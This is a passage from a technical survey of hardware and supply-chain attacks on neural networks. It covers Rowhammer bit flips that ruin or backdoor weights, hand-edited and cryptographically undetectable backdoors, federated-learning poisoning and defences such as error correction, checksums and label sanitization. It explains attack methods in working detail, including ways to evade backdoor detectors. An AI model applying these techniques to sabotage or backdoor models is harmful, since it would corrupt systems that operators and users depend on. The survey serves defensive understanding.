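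A parameter counted as vulnerable if flipping one of its bits could remove more than a tenth of the network's accuracy. In nearly all the networks, between 40 and 51 per cent of the parameters were vulnerable. Every network also had some parameters in which one flip removed over 90 per cent of the network's accuracy.

Almost all the damage came from exponent bits, mainly the highest. In the five networks where flips in both directions were counted, every harmful flip changed a 0 to a 1. Most trained weights lie between −1 and 1, so their highest exponent bit is 0, and changing it to 1 makes the weight enormous. A flip from 1 to 0 in any exponent bit shrinks the weight, which therefore changes by less than its original size.

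The sign of the weight explains why the share is close to half. Most of these networks use the ReLU function, which replaces a unit's negative sums with zero. An enormous positive weight gives the unit an enormous output, which overwhelms the other values in later layers. An enormous negative weight usually makes the unit output zero, and the network still works without it. When Hong and colleagues replaced ReLU with a function that lets negative values through, the vulnerable share in one digit network rose from 50 to 99 per cent. Doubling the width of the layers left the share almost unchanged, and so did two common training techniques that keep weights small.

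An attacker therefore needs very little knowledge of such a network. For VGG16, the 138-million-parameter network, inverting the highest exponent bit of a randomly chosen parameter succeeds about 42 per cent of the time. If the attacker can't choose the bit either, the chance is at least 42/32 per cent, or about 1.3 per cent, per flip, and the attacker can keep trying.

Hong and colleagues simulated that last attacker using recorded faults from 12 sets of memory chips, because results from physical tests on their own chips would have been hard to generalize. They ran the attack 25 times on each set, with up to 300 attempts per run, and confined the flips to the memory of the program running VGG16. On average, 15.6 of the 25 runs damaged the network, ranging from one run on the set with the fewest suitable faults to 24 on the set with the most. Only six of the 300 runs crashed the program,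 since the weights take up most of its memory.

A single flip can also be used for an integrity attack. In three smaller networks, Hong and colleagues found flips that made the network assign one chosen image to a chosen wrong class while reducing overall accuracy by less than 5 per cent.

### Searching a quantized network

Quantization seemed to remove this weakness. Hong and colleagues converted a digit-recognition network to 8-bit integers and found that none of its 62,600 parameters was vulnerable to a single bit flip. Rakin and colleagues flipped 100 random weight bits in an 8-bit version of ResNet-18, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, and its accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

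Rakin and colleagues then showed that an attacker who chooses the bits well needs far fewer. The attacker wants to

maximize over the altered bits: the network's loss on a sample of inputs, subject to at most N flips

As with label flips, there are far too many combinations to try. But the attacker can estimate how much a flip raises the loss by multiplying the gradient for that weight by the change in the weight. Suppose a weight of 0.3 has a step size of 0.004, and the loss rises at a rate of 2 per unit as the weight falls. Flipping the highest bit lowers the weight by 0.512, so the loss should rise by about 1.02. Flipping the lowest bit lowers it by 0.004, for an estimated rise of 0.008.

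The gradient accurately predicts the change in loss only for small changes to a weight, and bit flips often cause large ones. The attacker therefore uses the gradient only to select one candidate bit in each layer, then measures the loss with each candidate flipped. The attacker keeps the most damaging flip, restores the other bits and repeats the search on the altered network. Rakin and colleagues call this a progressive bit search. The attacker recomputes the gradient each time because each flip changes the effects of the others.

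They used 256 photographs for the search and took the network's own original answers as the correct ones, so the attacker needs no training data or labels. Random guessing among 1,000 classes is right 0.1 per cent of the time. The median number of flips needed to push accuracy below 0.2 per cent, in five trials each, was:

| Network | Bits used for weights | Accuracy before the attack | Flips needed |
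|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 489 million | 56.1% | 17 |
| ResNet-18 | 94 million | 69.5% | 13 |
| ResNet-34 | 174 million | 73.1% | 11 |
| ResNet-50 | 204 million | 75.8% | 11 |

Using fewer bits per weight did not clearly make networks harder to attack. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, attacks needed about as many flips with 4-bit weights as with 8-bit weights, usually under 20. An integer with fewer bits has fewer possible values, but they are spaced further apart, so flipping the highest bit still changes the weight by about as much as the layer's largest weight.

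Rakin and colleagues suggest that a few flips do so much harm because later layers amplify errors from earlier ones. In one network, 20 flips in the first layer reduced accuracy to about 10 per cent, the level expected from random guessing, while 20 flips in the last layer left it at 85 per cent. They add that this may not hold for every design, and in the ResNet networks the bits chosen for flipping were spread fairly evenly across the layers.

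The search produced a list of bits to flip but did not show that an attacker could flip them. Only some memory cells are susceptible to Rowhammer, and their positions differ from chip to chip. In *ROBBIN*, which uses bit flips to plant a backdoor, Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that 0.05 per cent of cells are susceptible and point out that unintended flips nearby can spoil a carefully planned set of flips.

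Yao, Rakin and Fan (2020), in *DeepHammer*, took the first of these limits into account by searching only for bits that the victim's memory could flip. They tested the attack on real machines against 12 types of image and speech network, all with 8-bit weights. Between 2 and 24 flips reduced accuracy to roughly that of random guessing, and the attack took minutes. Often more than one set of bits worked, so the attacker had some choice when a particular bit would not flip.

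The attack still depended on flipping exactly the planned bits. Extra flips made it less effective, and 99 per cent of single random flips in quantized weights had no observable effect on accuracy. Yao and colleagues also assumed that the attacker knew the network's weights and could read the file containing them. This is plausible for a public network that many companies download, but less so for a private one.

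### Graphics memory

The earlier attacks on real hardware targeted the main memory of ordinary processors. Most large networks run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have separate memory of a different design. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) reported the first Rowhammer flips on a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA A6000. They found eight flips in the four sections of memory they tested. The same methods produced none on an NVIDIA A100 or an RTX 3080.

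They used four of the eight flips against five image classifiers with 16-bit floating-point weights. Two of the four could reach the highest exponent bit of a weight, and one of these reduced average accuracy from 71.26 to 0.08 per cent. The often quoted fall from 80 per cent to below 0.5 per cent is for ResNet-50, the most accurate of the five. The other two flips reached only mantissa bits, and average accuracy fell by 0.02 percentage points.

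These are the worst results from 50 attempts on each network, with a different weight affected each time. The attacker needed far fewer than 50. For one of the two harmful flips, the worst of the first two attempts removed on average 20 per cent of a network's accuracy, and the worst of the first eight removed over 99 per cent. This agrees with Hong and colleagues' earlier finding, from simulation, that a large share of weights are vulnerable if the right bit flips.

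Networks with 32-bit weights were not damaged in this way because none of the eight flips fell on their highest exponent bit. Such a bit occurs in every second byte of memory holding 16-bit weights, but only in every fourth byte holding 32-bit weights. Lin and colleagues expect that testing more of the memory would reveal flips that work against 32-bit weights as well, so the result does not show that the longer format is safe. Hong and colleagues' experiments suggest that 32-bit weights are also vulnerable.

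The absence of flips on the other two cards is also hard to interpret. The A100 has a different type of memory with built-in error correction, which could hide single flips. The RTX 3080 in the test was a laptop version whose memory chips may be less susceptible. Lin and colleagues told NVIDIA about the fault in January 2025. When they wrote their paper, NVIDIA had confirmed the fault and was still investigating a fix.

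### The numbers that quantization leaves wide

*Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026), a preprint, showed that quantization gives partial protection against bit flips only if the flips are spread evenly over all the parameters. The evidence up to 2025 had suggested that a quantized network could survive random flips, and that an attacker who wanted to ruin it needed the weights, a gradient calculation and control over exact bits.

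Networks described as 8-bit usually have a few parameters in wider formats, because rounding them would reduce accuracy. These include the 32-bit biases in image classifiers and, in language models, the normalization weights, which rescale the values passing between layers. In the six convolutional networks that Abumandour and colleagues tested, 8-bit numbers made up between 90.3 and 99.8 per cent of the parameter bits, and in four language models the quantized weights made up more than 99.96 per cent. A random flip therefore almost always lands in a quantized weight and has little effect.

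To compare the two kinds of parameter, they inverted one random bit at a time in each tensor (a block of parameters of the same kind in one layer) and measured the squared change in the network's output scores. In the six convolutional networks, the average squared change from a flip was 65 to 12,000 times as large in the median bias tensor as in the median quantized weight tensor, which means the scores typically changed by about 8 to 110 times as much. In ResNet-18, the median flip in a wide parameter reduced accuracy by 75 percentage points, while the median flip in a quantized weight did not reduce it.

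The effect of a bit flip depends on more than the size of the changed number. A weight affects a sum in proportion to the input it multiplies, so it has no effect when that input is zero. A convolutional network applies each filter across the whole image to produce a channel, and it adds the same bias to every output in that channel, whatever the input. Flipping a high bit in that bias pushes the entire channel to the end of its range, so the channel no longer carries information about the image.

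Limiting the range of every parameter protected Hong and colleagues' 8-bit networks, but most practical quantization schemes do not do this. Their method converted the parameters in all layers to integers between 0 and 255, apparently leaving no wide numbers to attack. They also tested a version with weights of only −1 and 1, except in the first layer, which they left unchanged. About 1 per cent of that version's parameters remained vulnerable, most of them in the first and last layers.

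Abumandour and colleagues built an attack on this difference, in which the attacker inverts random bits among the wide parameters. The attacker has to know the network's design but not its weights, and needs no data and no gradients. A run succeeded when the network did no better than someone who always names the most common class. At first they assumed ideal placement, meaning that every bit the attacker selects really flips:

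| Networks | Flips allowed | Successful runs | Median flips in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six convolutional networks | 32 | At least 89.8% | At most 14 |
| Four language models | 64 | At least 81.5% | At most 24 |

For comparison, 64 random flips over all the parameters left the median accuracy almost unchanged in five of the six convolutional networks. In the sixth, a small speech network with almost a tenth of its parameter bits in wide numbers, random flips ruined the network in a third of the runs. On four of the convolutional networks, the progressive bit search, which uses full knowledge of the weights, needed between 6 and 19 flips. The median successful run of the new attack, which instead relies on choosing the right kind of parameter, needed 2 to 4.

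Accepting any bit also makes the attack feasible on memory with very few faulty cells. Suppose one cell in 100 million is susceptible and the attacker can use any of the 262,144 pages in a gigabyte of memory. The chance that at least one page has a susceptible cell at one exact position is about 0.26 per cent. If the attacker accepts any bit of 35 biases on the same page, 1,120 positions are suitable and the chance rises to about 95 per cent. In simulations at this fault rate, the new attack succeeded in up to 84 per cent of runs on some networks, while three earlier methods never succeeded.

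The attack was somewhat weaker under realistic conditions, but still severe. On a desktop computer with real Rowhammer flips, the median attack reduced all four language models to 25 per cent accuracy, which is chance on a test with four possible answers. An average of 64 to 67 flips reached the wide parameters of each language model, far more than the ideal attack had needed. In the same experiment, ResNet-50 fell from 96.1 to 21.6 per cent, still above chance. These figures come from one machine, and nobody else appears to have repeated the experiment.

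Shortening the weights or training the network further did not remove the weakness. With weights of 4 or 6 bits instead of 8, the attack still succeeded in at least 94.6 per cent of runs on the three networks tested, because the wide parameters kept their width. In another experiment, the victim continued to train its network for 50 rounds while the attacker inverted up to four bits per round. Four of the six convolutional networks fell to chance accuracy in every run. The other two partly recovered between flips, but ResNet-18's average accuracy still fell from 94.7 to 16.4 per cent and ResNet-50's from 96.1 to 24.6 per cent.

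### Defences for stored weights

Some defences try to stop the flips. Many memory chips detect rows that a program accesses unusually often and refresh their neighbours early, but both Lin's and Abumandour's groups got past such protection. A newer memory standard provides for an access counter in every row, which requires new chips. Operators can also keep the memory of different programs physically apart. Abumandour and colleagues expect this to stop their attack, as it would any Rowhammer attack between programs. They cite one such system that uses 7.2 per cent more memory on average.

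Error-correcting memory stores extra bits alongside the data so that the hardware can correct one wrong bit in a group and detect two. It would have corrected the single flips on the A6000, where systems leave it off by default. Lin and colleagues found that switching it on slowed machine learning programs by 3 to 10 per cent, and they cite a loss of 6.5 per cent of the memory. This seems acceptable on a shared machine. Three or more flips in one group can still cause the hardware to make a wrong correction, and researchers have shown Rowhammer flips on error-correcting memory. But several flips are much less likely to fall in the same small group when susceptible cells are rare.

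A checksum can detect a flip after it happens. The program computes a short code from the stored weights, recomputes it from time to time and reloads the network if the code has changed. To save time, some designs check only the layers or bits that a gradient search would select. One of these, RADAR, concentrates on the highest bits of 8-bit weights because earlier attacks nearly always flipped those. Abumandour and colleagues argue that such checks miss their attack, but they did not test this. Adding the wide parameters to the check could probably close this gap and should take little extra time, since they are a small part of the network. Even then, the network gives wrong answers between the flip and the next check.

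Range limits are meant to contain the damage, but how well they work can depend heavily on the attack. Hong and colleagues capped the output of each unit at 6 in AlexNet, a network with 32-bit weights. The share of vulnerable parameters fell from 47 to 3 per cent, but accuracy fell from 57 to 40 per cent even without an attack. Setting each layer's cap at the largest value it normally produces preserved the accuracy and left 5 per cent of the parameters vulnerable. Such caps work well when a bit flip has raised a weight to 10³⁸.

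Limiting the range of each layer's outputs does not stop the attack on wide biases. A quantized network already limits its outputs to the range of an 8-bit number, and the added limits were identical to the existing ones in 91 per cent of the layers that Abumandour and colleagues examined. The added limits did not change the attack's success rate on any of the six convolutional networks. Stricter limits for each channel lowered it from 89.8 to 66.5 per cent on ResNet-50, but it stayed above 96 per cent on the other five. The attack can succeed within the limits because a channel stuck at the end of its permitted range is useless.

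Binary weights, which take only two values, make a gradient search much harder. In one study that Abumandour and colleagues cite, using binary weights raised the average number of flips needed to ruin a small network from 28 to 541. The biases are still multi-bit values, however, and making them binary as well would reduce accuracy too much.

Another approach compares the network's answers with those of a smaller second network and repeats the calculation when they disagree. When Abumandour and colleagues inverted 20 bits in each network, this check flagged more than 96 per cent of inputs. That would alert the operator, but repeating the calculation did not improve the answers because the damaged parameters were still in memory. The check would be more useful if the program reloaded both networks after an alarm.

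### Sharing the victim's hardware

All the Rowhammer attacks described here require the attacker to run a program on the same physical machine as the neural network, and the GPU attack requires running it on the same graphics card. An outsider who can only send inputs to a classifier over the internet cannot carry them out, and they pose little risk to a company that runs its classifier on its own locked-down machines.

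Cloud companies often place several customers on one machine to save money. An attacker needs only an ordinary account on that machine, without administrator rights. Lin and colleagues describe services in which several customers take turns on one graphics card, often for about a quarter of a second at a time, while their data stay in its memory. Some cloud customers can also switch off error correction. However, NVIDIA offers two modes that prevent the attack on graphics memory by keeping the attacker's data from lying next to the victim's. One gives each customer separate memory channels, and the other reserves the whole card for one customer.

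Someone who can flip bits in another program's memory may be able to take control of the whole machine, and usually has more reason to do that than to break a classifier. Yao and colleagues assume that the operator has protected the operating system against this, so the network's weights are among the remaining targets. A classifier that suddenly performs at chance level is also easy to notice, and the operator can quickly reload it from disk, although the attacker can strike again.

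The public record is consistent with a threat that works in the laboratory but is awkward to use. Researchers ran the experiments on machines or in simulations that they controlled. In *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from the Japan AI Safety Institute, Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025) count Rowhammer among eleven known types of attack on AI systems. They note that Rowhammer is missing from MITRE ATLAS, a widely used catalogue that links attack methods to documented cases.

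The objection has nevertheless weakened in one respect since 2019. To attack a quantized network, an attacker used to need a shared machine, the weights and a particular set of faulty cells. Abumandour and colleagues removed the need for the weights and greatly relaxed the requirement for particular faulty cells, so the need for a shared machine is now the main obstacle. For an operator who rents space on such a machine, separating customers' memory and switching on error correction matter more than the number of bits in each weight.

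## Rewritten weights and malicious model updates, from 2017

Someone who supplies a model, or edits it before the victim downloads it, can change any of its weights, whereas a Rowhammer attacker has to share a machine with the victim and can change only a few bits. *Neural Trojans* (Liu, Xie and Srivastava, 2017) described this threat for companies that buy a trained network. The buyer knows nothing about the training, so the seller can hide malicious behaviour in the weights. Because buyers can test accuracy, these attackers mostly plant backdoors. In federated learning, a participant can also try to ruin the shared model.

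### Retraining a finished network

In *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (2018), Liu, Ma and colleagues studied an attacker who downloads a public network, plants a backdoor and publishes the altered version. They first described the attack in a 2017 technical report. The attacker has the weights but none of the training data, which publishers often keep private. In their conference slides, Liu and colleagues noted that users had downloaded Mozilla's speech recognition model over 16,000 times in two months, and that nobody had a way to validate such networks.

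Liu and colleagues tried the obvious method on a face recognition network, which was to stamp a logo on some public photographs, label them all as one person and continue the training. When they then stamped the logo on photographs of people the network already knew, it identified only 36 per cent of them as that person. Continued training had changed the weights only slightly, and the logo affected the output less than what the network had already learned about those faces.

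Their solution was to derive the trigger from the network itself:

1. The attacker chooses a shape for the trigger and a well-connected unit inside the network, then adjusts the pixels within the shape until the unit's output is very large. In one example, it rose from 0.1 to 10.
2. The attacker makes substitute training images. For each person the network can recognize, the attacker starts from an average face and adjusts it until the network is almost certain that it shows that person. The result rarely looks like the person but works as training data.
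3. The attacker retrains only the layers after the chosen unit. Each substitute image appears once with its own label and once with the trigger and the attacker's label.

The retraining strengthens the connection from the chosen unit to the attacker's class. It also weakens other connections to that class, so that the model doesn't assign ordinary images to it.

Liu and colleagues attacked five networks. Four recognized faces, spoken numbers, ages and the attitude of a sentence, and the fifth steered a simulated car. The attack raised the error on the original data by an average of 2.35 percentage points, and the trigger worked about 97 per cent of the time. Each attack took minutes to hours on a laptop.

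### Editing the weights by hand

The changes to the weights can be very small. Garg and colleagues (2020), in *Can Adversarial Weight Perturbations Inject Neural Backdoors?*, limited how far any single weight could move and searched within that limit for weights that made the network respond to the trigger but otherwise keep its original answers. They succeeded in several applications. But a user can disrupt such small changes by adding random noise to the weights.

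Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021), in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, planted backdoors without training. They set each unit's output to zero and measured accuracy on about 100 inputs to find units the network could do without. Of those units, they chose the ones whose responses differed most between inputs with and without the trigger, then edited the weights around them.

Suppose such a unit's weighted sum is between 0 and 2 for ordinary inputs and 5 when the trigger is present. Doubling the incoming weights raises the range for ordinary inputs to between 0 and 4 and the value for the trigger to 10. With ReLU, a bias of −4 then makes the unit output 0 for every ordinary input and 6 for inputs with the trigger. If the attacker gives the connection from this unit to the chosen class a weight of 3, the unit adds 18 to that class's score when the trigger is present and nothing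 otherwise.

In image networks, the attacker can also copy the trigger's pattern into a filter of the first layer, so that the filter responds strongly wherever the pattern appears. When Hong and colleagues tested the attack on four image collections and four network designs, the trigger worked at least 96 per cent of the time, and accuracy fell by at most about 3 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, the attacker needed only 50 sample images, while planting a comparable backdoor through the training data took at least 1,000 poisoned images.

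The attacker can also design the backdoor to evade a known test. Neural Cleanse, a widely used detector, searches for a small pattern that makes a network assign nearly all inputs to one class. It flagged the altered digit networks at most 10 per cent of the time when the trigger was a checkerboard larger than 12 by 12 pixels. But such a trigger covers more than 18 per cent of the image, so a person looking at the input would easily see it.

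Hong and colleagues believe that no test can find every backdoor in an arbitrary network. They compare the problem to checking a compiled program from an untrusted supplier, where tools can recognize known malicious code but cannot rule out a new kind.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved a version of this claim for certain classifiers. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets its holder get any application approved by changing a few unimportant digits, such as the last digits of the loan amount.

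Their first construction works for any classifier and uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can compute a valid signature for a message, but anyone with the matching public key can check one. The attacker adds such a check to the classifier, which treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives the answer the attacker chose. Ordinary inputs practically never contain a valid signature, so accuracy stays the same.

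The proof assumes, as much of cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but impractical to reverse. If they do, nobody without the key can efficiently find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. Seeing many triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make a new one. But this construction doesn't hide the signature check, so an inspector who reads the weights may find it.

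The second construction hides the backdoor even from an inspector who has the weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training. It applies to a network with one hidden layer of cosine units. The weights into that layer are random and fixed, and training sets only the output weights. The attacker trains the network honestly but draws the random weights from a slightly different distribution, which contains a secret direction.

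Adding the key to an input shifts the angle inside every cosine by about half a turn, which reverses the sign of every unit's output. For example, if two units output 0.8 and −0.3 and their output weights are 1 and 2, the score is 0.2. Adding the key changes the outputs to −0.8 and 0.3 and the score to −0.2, so the classifier gives the opposite answer. With honestly drawn weights, adding the key would shift each angle by a different amount.

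This proof assumes that certain lattice problems, which concern short vectors in high-dimensional grids, have no efficient solution. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on similar problems. If the assumption holds, no efficient test can distinguish the altered network from an honestly trained one. Goldwasser and colleagues gave a similar construction for a one-layer ReLU network, under a different assumption.

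They did not prove that such hidden backdoors are possible in ordinary deep networks, where training changes all the weights. It is not known whether the hidden backdoor would survive that training. The second backdoor is easy to copy, because anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract the two to get the key. Nobody had shown how to make a backdoor that is both hidden from someone who reads the weights and impossible to copy.

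A user may be able to disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues analysed a classifier that adds random noise to each input several times and averages its outputs. This works if the noise is much larger than the change the attacker makes to the input. An attacker who knows the noise level can prepare a larger change, and increasing the noise further makes the classifier less accurate.

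An attacker who can only poison the labels of training data cannot achieve this kind of secrecy. Kaneko (2026) proved this in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. If training on some number of labelled examples teaches a network which inputs carry the trigger, a defender with as many examples can run the same training and learn the same rule. The attacker therefore cannot use poisoning to plant a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

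Kaneko's experiments on four language models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, agree with the proof. The attack and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded when the trigger depended on a single secret position in the text, and both did no better than chance when the rule was as hard to learn as a known cryptographic problem. However, the defender needs labelled examples of inputs with the trigger, which may be hard to get before an attack. The proof also doesn't cover attackers who write the weights or choose the random numbers used in training, which are the methods Goldwasser and colleagues used.

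### Backdoors from flipped bits

An attacker can also plant a backdoor in a network that is already running, by flipping bits of its weights in memory. *TBT* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019), the first such method, resembles the attack of Liu, Ma and colleagues. The attacker finds the units with the most influence on the chosen class, computes a trigger that makes them produce large outputs, and calculates new values for only the weights from those units to that class. The attacker then flips the bits that differ between the old and new weights. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, flipping 84 weight bits out of 88 million sent 92 per cent of test images with the trigger to the chosen class.

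Later methods needed fewer flips. *Hardly Perceptible Trojan Attack against Neural Networks with Bit Flips* (2022) compares two of them on the same kind of network. ProFlip needed 12 flips to reach a success rate of 97.9 per cent and lowered ordinary accuracy from 93.1 to 90.3 per cent. The paper's own method needed 10 flips to reach a success rate of 98.7 per cent, with no loss of accuracy.

By 2025, an attacker could plant a backdoor by flipping a single bit. *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) describes OneFlip, which attacks networks with full-precision weights. Across four image collections, its trigger worked 99.6 per cent of the time on average, while accuracy fell by an average of 0.06 per cent. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* (2025) describes a similar attack on quantized networks.

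A single bit flip can be enough if it enlarges a weight leading from a unit whose output is close to zero on ordinary inputs. In the 32-bit format, for example, flipping the lowest exponent bit of 0.75 changes it to 1.5. If the trigger makes the unit output 10, the flip adds 7.5 to the score of the attacker's class, but it adds nothing on an ordinary input for which the unit outputs zero.

But Rowhammer rarely flips exactly one bit. Roy and colleagues re-tested OneFlip on memory modules from three manufacturers and included every bit flip that hammering caused. On the module with the fewest weak cells, OneFlip worked well against a small network, ResNet-20. On the other two, the network's ordinary accuracy fell from 90 per cent to 78 and 64 per cent, and the trigger worked only 83 and 67 per cent of the time. The accuracy of a larger network, VGG-16, fell from 93 per cent to between 53 and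 75 per cent. An operator would probably notice such losses, so the backdoor would no longer be hidden.

Roy and colleagues then designed an attack that uses the unwanted flips. The attacker first maps the weak cells of the victim's memory, then places the network's weights so that all the resulting flips together produce the backdoor. On all three modules, the trigger worked about 90 per cent of the time and accuracy stayed above 83 per cent. The flips were only partly responsible for the trigger's success. In a related test on ResNet-20 with 32-bit weights, the trigger patch alone made the undamaged network misclassify 49 per cent of images.

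A defender can use the same map to keep weights out of the weak parts of memory. This leaves most of the memory available for weights on a module where 7 per cent of the pages contain weak cells, but much less on one where 61 per cent do.

### One participant among ten

In federated learning, a server sends the current parameters of a shared model to many participants, such as phones or hospitals. Each participant trains the model on its own data and returns an update, which lists its proposed changes to the parameters. The server averages the updates and applies the result, then starts another round. The training data stay with the participants, so the server cannot check them for poisoned examples. A malicious participant can also skip training and send arbitrary numbers as its update.

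Suppose there are ten participants and one parameter. Nine honest participants want to raise the parameter by 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and so on up to 1.4, which is 1.0 on average. The attacker knows or guesses this average and chooses the tenth update:

| Tenth update | Average of all ten | Median of all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (honest) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| −9 | 0 | 0.95 |
| −19 | −1.0 | 0.95 |

The nine honest updates add up to 9, so an update of −9 cancels them and the model doesn't change in that round. An update of −19 makes the average −1, which moves the model just as far in the wrong direction. To produce any average a across the ten updates, the attacker sends 10a − 9.

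The median depends on how the updates rank by value, so making the false one more extreme has no further effect. A trimmed mean, which leaves out the largest and smallest updates before averaging, also gives 0.95 here. With either rule, the attacker slows the training slightly but does not stop it.

Several attackers can move the median further, especially if the honest updates vary widely. If three attackers join the nine honest participants and all send very low values, the median falls to 0.85. If the honest updates instead range from −1 to 3, again evenly spaced around 1.0, the same three attackers can pull the median down to 0.25. Honest updates often vary because the participants have different data. For example, one hospital may treat mostly children and another mostly the elderly.

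Fang and colleagues showed in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2020) that attackers can exploit this variation. The attackers estimate which way the honest updates would move each parameter, then send values that push it the other way but are not extreme enough for the server's rule to discard. The attacks substantially raised the error of models trained under several rules meant to be robust, including the median and the trimmed mean.

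Shejwalkar and colleagues (2022) replied in *Back to the Drawing Board* that these attacks assume far more compromised participants than a large service would face. With a realistic share of compromised participants, the attacks did little harm, even when the server used only simple defences such as limiting the size of each update. In the example with ten participants, a limit of 1.5 would let the attacker lower the average only to 0.75. With 999 honest participants and one attacker, the average would fall only to 0.9975.

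The two findings are compatible because they concern different shares of attackers. An attacker would have to compromise 100,000 phones to control a tenth of the participants in a service with a million phones, but only one hospital in a group of ten. Shejwalkar and colleagues' reassuring finding therefore applies mainly to large services.

A backdoor may need less influence than an attack on overall accuracy because, as with poisoned training sets, clean data do little to counteract it. If ten updates are averaged and one parameter matters only when the trigger is present, the nine honest updates to that parameter are zero. An attacker whose update is limited to 1.5 then raises the parameter by 0.15 in each round, or by 3 after 20 rounds. Taking the median instead of the mean would block this attack completely, but real networks seldom have a separate parameter for a trigger.

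### Checking a downloaded model

A model file can be dangerous even if nobody has altered its weights, because some file formats can contain code that the computer runs when it loads the model. Kiribuchi and colleagues therefore list code injection and model poisoning as separate attacks. They note that MITRE ATLAS covers both, with entries for unsafe model files and poisoned published models, while NIST's taxonomy has no entry for code injection.

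Reports of malicious models in public repositories can refer to code hidden in the model file or to a backdoor in the weights. Hidden code can take over the user's computer even if the model classifies everything correctly. A scanner that looks for such code will not detect a backdoor in the weights. A file format that stores only numbers keeps out the code, but the stored weights can still contain a backdoor.

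Digital signatures can be used both to hide a backdoor and to protect a model file. If an attacker downloads a signed model, edits it and republishes it under the original publisher's name, the signature check fails. But the signature only shows that the file has not changed since the publisher signed it, so it does not protect against a dishonest publisher who signs a model that already has a backdoor.

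A provenance record goes further by listing a model's starting weights, its training data, the training program and who ran it. The user then has to trust the record or verify it. Goldwasser's and Hong's groups both suggest that the trainer should supply a cryptographic proof that it followed the agreed procedure. Goldwasser and colleagues note that such a proof must also cover the random numbers used in training, since their second construction changes only those numbers. The user could supply these numbers, or several parties could generate them together.

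Proofs of this kind require much more computing than the training. Repeating the training is not a reliable check either, because graphics processors can produce slightly different results each time. Goldwasser and colleagues add that verification is much harder if the user is also paying for expertise and so cannot specify the right procedure in advance.

A user who has a trusted copy of a model can compare a new version with it bit by bit, which reveals even a single altered weight. This doesn't work if the new version was legitimately trained further or quantized, since most of its weights may then differ. It also misses bit flips in memory unless the user checks the running copy. As Roy and colleagues point out, an auditor who reloads the model from disk gets clean weights and finds no trace of the attack.

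Many users fine-tune a downloaded model on their own data, but this may not remove a backdoor. When Hong and colleagues retrained their altered networks for five rounds on clean data, the trigger's success rate fell by only about 11 per cent. Gradient descent changes a weight only if a small change to it would affect the loss. The hand-edited unit in the example outputs zero for every ordinary input, so the weights into and out of it have no such effect on clean data. Fine-tuning therefore does not change them until changes elsewhere in the network make the unit active on that data.

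Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can rebuild any network so that it gives the same answers but fine-tuning by gradient descent never changes it. The rebuilt network has one extra layer and is similar in size. The idea resembles storing a weight of 2 as three copies and using their median. A small change to any one copy leaves the median at 2, so the gradient for each copy is zero. The theorem applies only to gradient descent. In the three-copy example, adding a little random noise to the copies would make the median trainable again. A user would also notice that the network learns nothing from new data.

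Hong and colleagues accept that fine-tuning will always remove a backdoor if it goes on long enough. But by then the user has more or less trained the network from scratch, and they downloaded it to avoid doing that.

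## Defences against poisoned data and what they can prove, from 2017

An operator who trains a classifier on data from outsiders can try to remove or correct the poisoned examples before training. Reject On Negative Impact, a test proposed for spam filters in 2008, retrains the filter for every message it checks, which is too slow for a large training set. Later defences check where each example lies relative to the others. Since 2017, researchers have also tried to prove how much damage poisoned data can still do to a defended classifier, including through attacks not yet invented.

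### Removing outliers and correcting labels

The most common form of data sanitization removes outliers. A simple filter discards every example that is too far from the average of its class. This assumes that harmful examples look unusual, since an example that resembles ordinary data should barely change the classifier. The assumption holds for the nearest-mean classifier with negative examples at 1, 2 and 3 and a planted one at 20. The average of all four is 6.5, so a filter that discards anything more than 10 away from it removes the planted example and keeps the others.

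Label flips are harder to find in this way, because the attacker leaves the features of genuine examples unchanged. *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2018) relabels an example when enough of its k nearest neighbours share a different label. The method relies on attackers flipping labels far from the boundary, where each flip does the most damage and nearly all the neighbours belong to the example's original class.

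They tested relabelling on linear classifiers trained on only 100 examples. Flipping 20 per cent of the labels, chosen one at a time, multiplied the error by 2.8 on breast tumour data, 6.0 on the digits 1 and 7, and 4.5 on spam. Relabelling brought the error back to about its original level on the tumour and spam data and left it slightly higher on the digits. It also raised the error slightly when there was no attack, because some genuine examples lie among neighbours of the other class.

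These conditions favoured the defender, who chose k using a clean validation set that the attacker could not touch. The attacker also did not try to avoid detection. If an attacker flips most of the labels in one region, the false labels there outnumber the true ones, and relabelling may change the remaining true labels to match. Paudice and his co-authors left such coordinated attacks to future work. When Calzavara's group used the same kind of relabelling against their attack on forests, it recovered only about half of the lost performance.

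### A limit on what can pass a filter

A defence that stops every known attack may fail against a new one. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) therefore calculated an approximate upper limit on the test loss that any attacker could cause after a given filter has removed outliers. In their analysis, the attacker knows the clean training data and the defence, and adds a fixed share of poisoned examples.

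The argument compares the trained classifier with some other rule. Suppose there are 100 clean examples, with 25 negatives at each of −2 and −1 and 25 positives at each of 1 and 2. The rule f(x) = x has a hinge loss of zero on all of them. The attacker may add three examples, and the filter accepts only values from −3 to 3. Each added example can give this rule a loss of at most 4, which happens for a positive at −3 or a negative at 3, so the rule's total loss on all 103 examples is at most 12.

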